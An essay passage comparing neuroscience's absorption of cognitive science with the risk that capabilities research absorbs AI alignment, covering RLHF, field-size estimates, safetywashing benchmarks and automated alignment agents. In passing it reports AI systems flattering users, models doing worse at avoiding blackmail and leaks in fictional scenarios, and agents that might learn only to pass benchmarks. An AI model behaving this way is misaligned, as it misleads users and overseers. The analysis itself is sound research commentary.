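None of these experiments tested the people who award grants or hire professors. The closest group was the 48 experts in Weisberg's study. Irrelevant neuroscience did not persuade them, and they rated good explanations lower when it was added. Weisberg also tested 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing to them, much as it did for the public, both before and after a semester of teaching. These samples are small, but the students' results matter because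 they still have to choose between a laboratory with a scanner and one without.

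## Was this absorption, a merger or progress?

Brain scans have helped decide a few arguments in psychology, and irrelevant remarks about the brain have made some bad explanations sound better. Some scientists and philosophers conclude from this mixed record that a better science replaced cognitive science, some that cognitive science merged with neuroscience, and others that psychology lost ground it should have kept.

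### The case for replacement

Boone and Piccinini argue most directly for replacement. They write that cognitive science "as traditionally conceived is on its way out", and they think it deserves to be. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Cognitive scientists could leave out the brain only if the autonomy thesis was true.
2. Their main reason for believing it was that the brain is a general-purpose digital computer.
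3. Evidence from neuroscience suggests that the brain is not a computer of that kind.
4. The structure of a thing limits what it can do, and what it has to do limits the structures it can have, so researchers need to study both together.
5. Cognitive neuroscientists do this, and traditional cognitive scientists did not.

Neurons illustrate the fourth step. A neuron can't fire again immediately after firing, which caps its rate at about 1,000 times a second and so restricts the codes the brain could use to send information. Likewise, a psychologist who thinks people store memories at numbered addresses, as a computer does, needs to find something in the brain that could hold the addresses.

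Boone and Piccinini propose replacing the old division of labour with multilevel mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity explains what the whole does. In a multilevel mechanism, each part is itself a mechanism with smaller parts. Marr had one level for physical machinery, but Boone and Piccinini have many, each with both a structure and a function. Neurons carry out the function of a circuit, and circuits carry out the function of a brain area. Boone and Piccinini don't expect molecules alone to explain memory, because an explanation must also show how the molecules affect neurons, how the neurons affect circuits, and so on up to behaviour.

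Their example is vision. Single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to lines at particular angles. Columns of these cells help to detect edges. Together the columns make up the area, which finds the boundaries of objects. Other areas use those boundaries to represent the objects.

A reviewer of Piccinini's later book, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this account omits the hard part. People can usually tell an edge where an object ends from a fold in a sheet of paper, and knowing which brain area does this doesn't explain how. The reviewer also found it striking that a 400-page book about explaining cognition never works through a real explanation.

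Hearing provides a better example. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and takes about 29 millionths of a second to travel each extra centimetre to the right ear. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could measure this delay. Nerve fibres from the two ears run to a row of neurons, and each neuron fires most when the signals from both ears reach it together. If the sound travels 2 centimetres further to the right ear, the right ear's signal starts 58 millionths of a second late. The neuron that fires most is the one that the left ear's signal takes 58 millionths of a second longer to reach than the right ear's, so its place in the row shows the direction of the sound.

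About forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found an arrangement like this in barn owls. In gerbils and guinea pigs, other researchers have found neurons that don't seem to form such a row, and these animals may instead work out a sound's direction from how strongly whole groups of neurons fire. A psychologist who measured only how well animals locate sounds could easily have concluded that they all use the same procedure. This is a good reason to study the brain, but Carr and Konishi were also looking for an arrangement that a psychologist had proposed.

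### Explanations that leave out neurons

Even if the autonomy thesis is false, explanations that never mention neurons may still be good. The reviewer's examples include theories of grammar and probabilistic (Bayesian) models of perception.

Suppose you see a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common, and light comes from above 90% of the time, the probability of a bump is:

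(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

So the disc should look like a bump, and like a dent if you turn the picture upside down, and people do see it this way. The percentages are invented, but the explanation makes a prediction that could have failed, and it contains nothing about the brain.

The reviewer compares such explanations to the gas law, which explains without describing molecules why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Adding detail doesn't always improve an explanation. An economist who blames inflation on growth in the money supply would gain nothing by describing the gears in the printing presses.

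Piccinini answers that psychological explanations of this sort are sketches of mechanisms, which explain something and would explain more with the neural details filled in. The reviewer asks why, in that case, anyone should discourage psychologists from producing them. Boone and Piccinini's own example makes this question hard to answer. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulse in a nerve by changes in how easily charge crosses its membrane. They did not know how the membrane changed. Later researchers knew, but often left out the details because the model then applied to more cases. If leaving out such details is good practice in explaining nerves, it could also be good practice in explaining mental arithmetic.

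The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that some models of how people recognise and categorise objects explain behaviour well, although their parts need not match particular parts of the brain. Mark Povich replied that these models are sketches of mechanisms, and cited imaging studies that use them to interpret brain activity. Povich has a point where only a scan could separate rival models, as with exemplar and prototype models. It is less obvious what a scan would add when one psychological model clearly predicts behaviour better than its rivals.

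The third step of the argument is also less secure than it looks. Piccinini thinks neural signals are a distinct kind of signal, neither digital nor analogue. But people who believe the mind computes with digital symbols already admit they don't know how the brain does it, and they rely on evidence from behaviour. The reviewer notes that Piccinini eventually concedes they may be right about some kinds of thinking.

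### Has the replacement happened?

Boone and Piccinini also make a claim about what scientists now do, which they support by tracing the careers of individual scientists. In 1993 John Anderson called the finding that production rules carry out cognitive skills "one of the most astounding and important discoveries in psychology". By 2008 he and his colleagues wrote that no single level could capture the full richness of cognition. Boone and Piccinini describe similar changes in Kosslyn, in McClelland, who helped found a centre for the neural basis of cognition, and in Anne Treisman, who studied attention.

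These people are important, but the list includes only those who changed. Zenon Pylyshyn kept arguing against Kosslyn's view of mental images, and in 2009 Randy Gallistel and Adam King published a book subtitled "Why Cognitive Science Will Transform Neuroscience". Petrovich and Viola warn about this kind of evidence. One can always find Fodor asking why it matters how far "north of the neck" the mind happens, or a philosopher who wants to discard psychology's categories and start again from brain data. Such people may be famous because their views are extreme.

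Petrovich and Viola also doubt that ordinary cognitive neuroscience describes multilevel mechanisms. Philosophers present this as an ideal, but most studies only compare the brain activity that goes with different mental processes. The survey by Tressoldi and his colleagues supports this. Linguists and many psychologists of perception still build theories without mentioning the brain. Boone and Piccinini describe the best work in cognitive neuroscience, so it would be fairer to compare it with the best work in cognitive science.

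### The case for a merger

The word "revolution" has a special meaning in the philosophy of science because of Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a mature science sometimes replaces its whole framework, or paradigm. Petrovich and Viola took two consequences from Kuhn that they could check against publication records. The old and new frameworks should be incommensurable, meaning that they divide up the world so differently that their followers can hardly communicate. Different people should also hold them. (Kuhn agreed with the physicist Max Planck that a new theory wins mainly because its opponents die.)

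Cognitive neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists increasingly cite each other, and more people now publish in both fields. If neuroscientists had abandoned cognitive psychology the way astronomers abandoned Ptolemy's theory of the planets, the two groups should rarely cite each other. Petrovich and Viola concluded that no Kuhnian revolution has occurred, "at least, not yet". They worry that if textbooks describe a revolution, young neuroscientists will ignore older psychology and waste time rediscovering it.

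Their evidence counts strongly against a Kuhnian revolution but less strongly against absorption, because one field can absorb another even when their researchers understand each other perfectly. Absorption and merger could both produce many shared citations and many people working in both fields, so counting these doesn't show which field set the terms.

William Bechtel and his colleagues describe the shift in friendlier terms, as cognitive science expanding down into the brain and out into the body and its surroundings. By Bechtel's account, as reported by Boone and Piccinini, psychology helped make the new field possible, because neuroscientists in the 1980s needed better experiments to connect cells and molecules to behaviour. They borrowed experiments from cognitive psychologists, ran them while recording brain activity, and revised some in light of the results.

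The mental categories also came from psychology, which isn't entirely a good thing. Poldrack searched the imaging literature and found studies that could be relabelled as locating the faculties proposed by Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, who thought bumps on the skull revealed character. If imaging can seem to locate categories that almost nobody believes in, it can also seem to locate psychology's current ones even if they are wrong. Poldrack proposes repeatedly using brain data and psychological theory to correct each other, as one would expect in a merger.

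### An uneven partnership

Tim Shallice, who had built the network model of reading errors with Hinton, thought the two fields were unequal partners. In *The Declining Influence of Cognitive Theorising* (2009), he contrasted a cognitive tradition rooted in logic, engineering and the philosophy of mind with a biomedical one rooted in anatomy and physiology. He believed the cognitive tradition was losing influence and asked whether that decline was justified.

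His evidence for the decline was a comparison of two journals. In 1989 and 1990, *Cognitive Neuropsychology* published 41 papers containing 28 models. In two 2008 issues of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, three of the 27 papers had cognitive models. He called this evidence "very flimsy", and it is, since the first journal specialised in such models and the second didn't. He assumed the decline anyway and went on to discuss its causes.

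Shallice considered three ways in which the cognitive tradition might have deserved to lose, and rejected all of them. Later evidence might have contradicted its theories, as happened to behaviourism. Brain imaging might have produced findings that the theories couldn't accommodate. Or neuroscientists might have come up with better theories. Imaging had mostly supported older ideas, such as the several routes for reading and Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of short-term memory. It had given less support to the split between recollection and familiarity, but by then behavioural experiments were raising doubts about that split too. As for better theories, realistic models of neurons were impressive but rare.

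Shallice therefore blamed the way scientists organise their work. Imaging teams are large, and their members often know little about one another's specialities, least of all cognitive science, which doctors and physicists rarely study. A team needs quick papers in prestigious journals to win its next grant, so the typical early imaging paper reported one experiment and gave an intuitive explanation for every active region. A good paper in cognitive psychology reports several experiments, each addressing a weakness in the one before.

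He also blamed his own side for preferring intellectual fights to building on what it had. The Baddeley and Hitch model of working memory has a controller and a few temporary stores, and a scientist from another field can grasp it in a minute. In 1999, the editors of an otherwise excellent book on working memory tried to satisfy all their contributors with a definition more than 100 words long. Shallice asked which version would spread more easily to other fields. Finally, he suggested that the triumph of capitalism had made scientists more receptive to reductionism, but he was unsure of this and gave no evidence for it.

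Shallice shows that cognitive theories had not been refuted, but psychologists can have good reasons to adopt a new instrument even when their theories are sound. Someone who accepts that there are several routes for reading may want to know where in the brain they run and what happens to them after a stroke. These reasons do not explain the weak papers, though, while Shallice's argument about incentives does.

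A year later, Cooper and Shallice (2010), in *Cognitive neuroscience*, described the field as a "troubled marriage" between cognitive science, which had more sophisticated concepts, and neuroscience, which had increasingly powerful methods. They saw great promise in the field for mental health and education, provided it kept the cognitive perspective and resisted reductionism.

### What psychology may have lost

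The clinical researcher Gregory Miller (not George Miller, who helped found cognitive science) makes a harsher complaint in *Mistreating Psychology in the Decades of the Brain* (2010). He argues that neuroscientists talk as if they knew how biological events cause psychological ones, when nobody does, and that talking this way does intellectual, clinical and political harm.

A study might find that a brain region is less active in people with depression, and a press release might then say that the region "underlies" depression. But the scan can't show whether low activity makes people sad or sadness lowers the activity. "Sad" and "less active" may also be two descriptions of the same event. If officials read "underlies" as "causes", they may prefer drugs to talking treatments without comparing the two.

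Eight years later Miller (2018), in *Challenges in the Relationships between Psychological and Biological Phenomena in Psychopathology*, still maintained that eliminative reduction, which would discard psychological concepts in favour of biological ones, "is not an option", though he said it was now widely embraced in neuroscience. Boone and Piccinini also reject it, because a science that discards thinking no longer tries to explain it. Miller's criticism therefore doesn't apply to them. Its importance depends on how many neuroscientists are reductionists, which no one in this debate has counted. A different position, that psychology and neuroscience study separate but complementary levels, is "implicitly popular", according to Marshall in *Relating Psychology and Neuroscience*.

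Some neuroscientists have complained too. Neuroscientists can now switch chosen cells on and off with light and map a brain's wiring. In "Neuroscience Needs Behavior", published in *Neuron* in 2017, John Krakauer, David Poeppel and three colleagues argued that these tools had encouraged a belief that explanation starts with cells and works upwards. Switching off a group of cells can show that an animal needs them for a task, but not what the task involves or by what steps the animal does it. The five thought researchers should usually work that out from behaviour before looking for the neurons involved.

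According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, neuroscientists immediately began arguing about the article on Twitter and in journal clubs, while most psychologists probably thought it obviously true. The column complained that funding from the BRAIN Initiative and the National Institute of Mental Health favoured research on cells and circuits, and asked the government to pay for shared data and standard tests of behaviour. It also named fields where neuroscientists need help from behavioural scientists. A task meant to measure attention in mice, for example, may measure what a psychologist studying people would call vigilance.

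Yael Niv, who studies how the brain learns from reward, went further in a 2021 article on "the primacy of behavioral research". She argued that researchers can learn more about a brain mechanism from a well-designed behavioural experiment than from many expensive neural studies, and she criticised funders and journals for treating behaviour as secondary.

The history of her own subject supports her. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught animals that one signal predicted an event, then added a second signal. The animals learned almost nothing about the second signal, though it had come before the event just as reliably. A rule in which animals associate whatever occurs together can't explain this, but a rule based on prediction error can. If a light already gives an expectation of 1 and the juice is worth 1, adding a tone leaves the error at 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the animal learns nothing about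 the tone. Researchers had this evidence for the rule decades before Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons.

But the owl and gerbil studies support the opposite conclusion, because the recordings revealed a difference that behaviour could easily have hidden. Which kind of evidence helps more depends on the question, and a funder who favours one kind by default will sometimes choose badly.

### Two questions in one argument

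Much of this debate mixes two questions, whether neuroscience gives better explanations of the mind and whether money and prestige drew more people into the field than those explanations justified. Boone and Piccinini mainly answer the first question, while Shallice and Niv are at least as concerned with the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain methods deserved 20% of the effort in cognitive psychology, and that their share rose from 5% in 1980 to 50% now. Then the rise from 5% to 20% was progress and the rise from 20% to 50% was excess, so people who welcome the shift and people who object to it could both cite true facts. Nobody knows the real numbers, least of all the share that brain methods deserved.

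If neuroscience had spread because of its explanations, it should have spread fastest in research on vision, reading and memory, where it has helped most. In Haslam and colleagues' count, it spread fastest in social and clinical psychology. This is only mild evidence that prestige mattered, because those fields had more room for growth. Shallice's example of neuroeconomics is similar evidence, since the field took its prefix from the brain although economists mostly need to understand how people decide.

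The evidence from grants is somewhat better. In 2005 the mental health institute announced a preference for behavioural research connected with biology, and a preference like that draws researchers toward such work whether or not the biology improves a particular study. Neuroscience probably did improve some explanations, and funding probably pushed the shift further than those improvements justified, but how much further is unknown.

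### The five signs

The name "cognitive science" has lost some of its appeal but is still in use. At an international cognitive science conference in 2010, Piccinini found that every session he attended relied heavily on evidence about the brain. Two psychologists there agreed with him that many researchers who would have called themselves cognitive scientists ten years earlier would now be reluctant to. This is the impression of three people, and the conference itself still had "cognitive science" in its title. The field's society and journal also keep the name, while some psychology departments have added "brain" to theirs.

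Neuroscientists did not become the majority of the field's researchers, since most of the cognitive science authors Petrovich and Viola counted had no neuroscience paper. But a student at one of the leading American psychology departments could reasonably have felt that neuroscience had absorbed the field.

Funding comes closest to showing absorption, at least in the United States. Health agencies had far more money to offer psychologists than the National Science Foundation did. But the National Institutes of Health had funded psychology before brain scanners existed, so to a large extent the same funder changed what it wanted to fund. Nobody has separated the money for cognitive neuroscience from the money for the rest of neuroscience, so the most that can be said from funding is that this was probably absorption.

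The questions researchers asked changed in imaging, but much less in linguistics, in research on reasoning or among people who build models of behaviour. Imaging researchers typically ask where in the brain something happens, which few cognitive scientists asked in the late 1970s. The psychologist John Kihlstrom noticed the same change in his own subject. He and a colleague had suggested studying brain-damaged patients to test theories in social psychology, but the social neuroscience that followed seemed to him to offer a new view of how to do social science. The things that imagers try to locate are still mostly psychologists' categories, though neighbouring fields can change these too. For the mental health institute's grid, an expert panel divided memory for facts and events into four parts, and the Association for Psychological Science's columnist, who works on memory, doubted that other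 memory researchers would choose the same four.

Judged by the evidence it uses, cognitive science was not absorbed. Brain activity can now count for or against a theory of the mind, as it did in the experiment with transparent faces and houses, but researchers still use response times and errors, and few theories have been rejected because of a scan alone. Hiring and grant committees may still prefer candidates who have brain data, but that preference affects who gets funded, not how theories are judged.

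So only funding comes close to meeting the strict definition of absorption. For research on human perception, memory and language, "merger" is the better word, with neuroscience as the richer partner. But the merger involved only part of neuroscience. Petrovich and Viola cite the philosopher John Bickle's point that most neuroscience is about molecules and cells, and the argument over "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" suggests that psychology had not much changed many of the people who do that work.

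## Could AI alignment be absorbed by capabilities research?

Brain research came to fund much of cognitive science but did not set its standards of evidence. AI alignment is a younger field, and the much larger field of capabilities research has already taken over one of its best-known methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as an alignment project at OpenAI in 2017, and about five years later it was a standard step in making a chatbot.

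### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably useful. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, because questions often come in lists. Nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. RLHF uses those judgements in three steps:

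1. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To turn two scores into a prediction, the reward model raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides the result for answer A by the sum of the two results. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person picks A is:

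4.48 ÷ (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73

If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The sum has the same form as the one in psychologists' models of categories, with similarity in place of the score. The weakness is that the reward model learns what people prefer, which isn't always what is true. Raters who like agreement will teach a model to agree with them.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, had written about the approach since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) he recalls considering a test with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to real people. In 2017 his group taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. A first attempt with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language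 project in 2019. After a second project the method looked ready for products, and some of the team split off to work on that, eventually under Ryan Lowe.

In 2022, Lowe's group reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Any company would want an improvement like that, whatever it thought about alignment. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

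### The argument over RLHF

Christiano wrote his post two months after that release, to answer people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good. He never believed that RLHF would be enough for very capable AI, since people can't reliably judge everything such a system does. But he thought researchers had to build the basic solution before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals need the same ingredients. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges. Before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

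Christiano's critics mainly argued that RLHF makes AI more useful, which brings in money and hastens dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

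Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, easy-to-use chat window, released when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Two OpenAI models of the period, one trained on examples and one with RLHF, differed only modestly.

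Their disagreement narrowed when they compared figures. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka thought the damage was greater, because the extra money went more directly into the most advanced AI.

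Another reader pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as the defence claims, then Christiano's group did little good by developing it, as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the good.

The size of the speed-up doesn't show whether alignment lost anything. Companies now improve RLHF to make better products, whether or not the improvements help with the failures Christiano had in mind. He says that RLHF research isn't automatically alignment research, and that people should justify it by the important failures it addresses. Companies' use of RLHF resembles brain imagers' borrowing of control tasks from cognitive psychologists, who lost nothing by it. Alignment would have been absorbed only if its researchers had moved into product work on RLHF and stopped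 asking the questions RLHF doesn't answer.

### Inside and outside the companies

The best available count of alignment researchers is Stephen McAleese's estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that AI safety, a field that includes alignment, had about 600 full-time technical staff, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

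His table gives Anthropic 40 technical staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 people make up about 15% of the total. Some readers thought this was much too low, and one believed that Google DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. McAleese agreed that he could be missing company staff, especially those who work on safety part of the time. But even if the true company figure were three times as high, it would be 270 of about 780, or roughly a third. Most of the people he counted work at universities, charities, small firms and government bodies.

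By his figures, technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. A reader guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, because the number of machine learning papers doubles about every two years and OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If safety grew by 21% a year and capabilities by 35%, the safety field would be two and a half times its present size in five years, but about 42% smaller relative to capabilities research. Psychologists who felt outnumbered by neuroscientists in the 2000s were often in the same position, with their own field growing but neuroscience growing faster.

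The careers of the people who built RLHF show how easily researchers move between AI companies and other employers. So far, the moves have not all been towards the companies. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical work at a small nonprofit. Irving went to DeepMind and later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team, left for Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded.

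### Who owns the models

Money is harder to trace, because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment. Outside the companies, the largest private funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, backed by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million.

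Researchers also need computing power, and their access to it can be insecure even when a company has promised it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align AI much smarter than people and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI then broke up the team.

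Outside researchers can usually test the most advanced models only through the companies' online services. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models this way and warn that nobody can repeat the runs exactly, because outsiders can't always control which version of a model answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) needed to know how much computation had gone into 26 models, but could find or estimate it for only 21.

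Alignment researchers are worse off here than psychologists were. A university that wanted brain scans could buy a scanner and recruit volunteers. The leading AI companies own both the instrument and the models that alignment researchers want to study. They can give researchers access, for example through research fellowships, but they can also withdraw it.

### Looking under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, the independent researcher John Wentworth argued that people had stayed in the field but changed what they work on. He compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks they work on problems they can make progress on instead of the problems that decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

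Wentworth links to earlier arguments for this instead of making the case himself, and spends the post explaining how it came about. Suppose two newcomers each get a few months' funding. One studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. The other studies debate, produces some small results and gets more funding. After enough rounds of this, the field consists mostly of people who chose easier problems, even if nobody intended that.

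Wentworth makes a similar argument about companies. A chief executive who wants to build the most advanced AI first also needs a safety plan. If one respected adviser thinks alignment is incompatible with racing and another's views leave some room for it, the chief executive will adopt the second adviser's views. This part of Wentworth's argument comes closest to describing absorption, because the company then decides which questions count as alignment. He also blames recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. He proposes recruiting people with the technical background of a postdoctoral physicist and keeping them mostly apart from the current field.

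Leo Gao, another AI researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people make progress anyway. He added that work that looks shallow can turn out to be the first step, recalling that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks for years because the networks seemed to imitate only the surface of language. Wentworth answered that the trouble in alignment was the success of the poor work, not its amount. But he conceded that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have.

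Later reviews on the forum were split. One reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in a leading training programme, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found his account of recruitment insightful, but thought people also do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

McAleese's table allows a rough check, since it gives each organisation one topic. Groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, had 18 people in 2023 and 8 in 2025. The drop came from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ended its technical programme and took up advocacy. Interpretability groups had 122 people and groups that test models for dangerous abilities had 100. (All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers,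 which can't be right.)

These numbers fit Wentworth's claim that theory has lost ground. They are weaker evidence that capabilities research is absorbing alignment, because a field can move towards easier problems without moving towards capabilities. The institute's leaders gave up on technical research because they were pessimistic about finishing it in time, and no company took over their questions. Interpretability and testing are also not obvious choices for someone trying only to make AI more capable.

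### What counts as safer

Ren and colleagues looked for absorption in the benchmarks that alignment researchers use to measure progress, suspecting that many of them mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as school mathematics and general knowledge. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

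Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. The differences in rank, squared and added, come to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The correlation is then:

1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both measures, 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Pairs of ordinary ability tests correlated at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with ability at 0.8 would look very much like another ability test. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

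| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
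| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. On MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to what RLHF trains for, how well a model pleased people depended largely on how capable it was. More capable models also flattered users more.

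The choice of formula can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the Brier score is a common way to measure it, with lower scores better. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. Another is 90% sure and right 80% of the time. The Brier score adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to accuracy × (1 − accuracy):

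- First model: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Second model: 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.17

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20.

Two readers raised objections in comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary by Ren and three co-authors. One pointed out that a benchmark can correlate strongly with capability yet barely differ between models, so nobody could use it to advertise progress. The other noted that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the training could explain the correlation. Adding models with particular safety training to the sample could also change the result. A co-author, replying as adamk, largely agreed with both but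 defended the correlations as a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

Ren's group also concluded more broadly that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. The correlations don't support that. If an alignment benchmark turns out to measure ability, the benchmark is bad, but what it was meant to measure may still be important and distinct from ability, as the group's own results on sycophancy suggest.

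Later work by Wang's group compared tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. The three tests that covered enough models to compare ranked the same 18 models quite differently. One pair of tests had seemed to show a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. Brain imaging researchers also found that small samples can produce misleading correlations.

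In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a main score of 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test.

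The same study has the most direct evidence that alignment doesn't always improve with ability. Models with more knowledge did better at multi-step customer-service tasks (0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios (−0.44). The study ran about 20 models once each, so this evidence is suggestive at most. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly found that training aimed at safety cut agents' vulnerabilities by much more than growth in general ability would predict.

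Published benchmarks may have little influence inside companies anyway. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based their own safety decisions on deliberate attacks by testers, records of real use and complaints from users, not on published benchmarks. One of the five described companies' published safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Another had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any developer used it.

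Five interviews can't show what the industry does, but if they are typical, companies decide whether to release a model mostly on evidence that outsiders can't see. Neuroscientists, by contrast, published their scans, so Coltheart could read and criticize them.

The name is even less informative in AI than it was in psychology. Ren's group noticed that people often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, and that grant applicants have a reason to use the word "safety". In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

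### The case for staying close

Many alignment researchers want to work near capabilities research. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to come when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous, because they can't observe the failures they now argue about until then. The teams that build such systems also have the infrastructure for training them, and Irving's team could not have tried RLHF on language models without it. A result that a company adopts also reaches people quickly. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

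Anthropic has gone further and used its models as alignment researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues automated the work because they see far more promising directions in alignment than people to pursue them.

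In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether such agents could reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents had to invent training methods and data that improved the safety scores without making the model less capable. By Anthropic's account, they succeeded on all ten. The best methods also worked on safety tests that the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers.

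This comes close to what Ren's group asked for, since the safety scores rose while ability stayed about the same. But the company that sells the model reported the result. The researchers also chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, which Wentworth would call looking under the streetlight. The held-back tests make it less likely that the agents only learned to pass particular benchmarks, but they can't show whether the methods would work on a failure without a benchmark.

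The study also complicates the question of who does alignment research. If AI agents do a growing share of it, the companies that own them supply more of the field's labor, even when the people directing the agents work elsewhere. A university group could test more ideas than before but depend on a capabilities company for every test. Cognitive science never faced this dependence. Neuroscience departments hired psychologists, but psychologists elsewhere did not rely on those departments for research labor.

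### Counterweights

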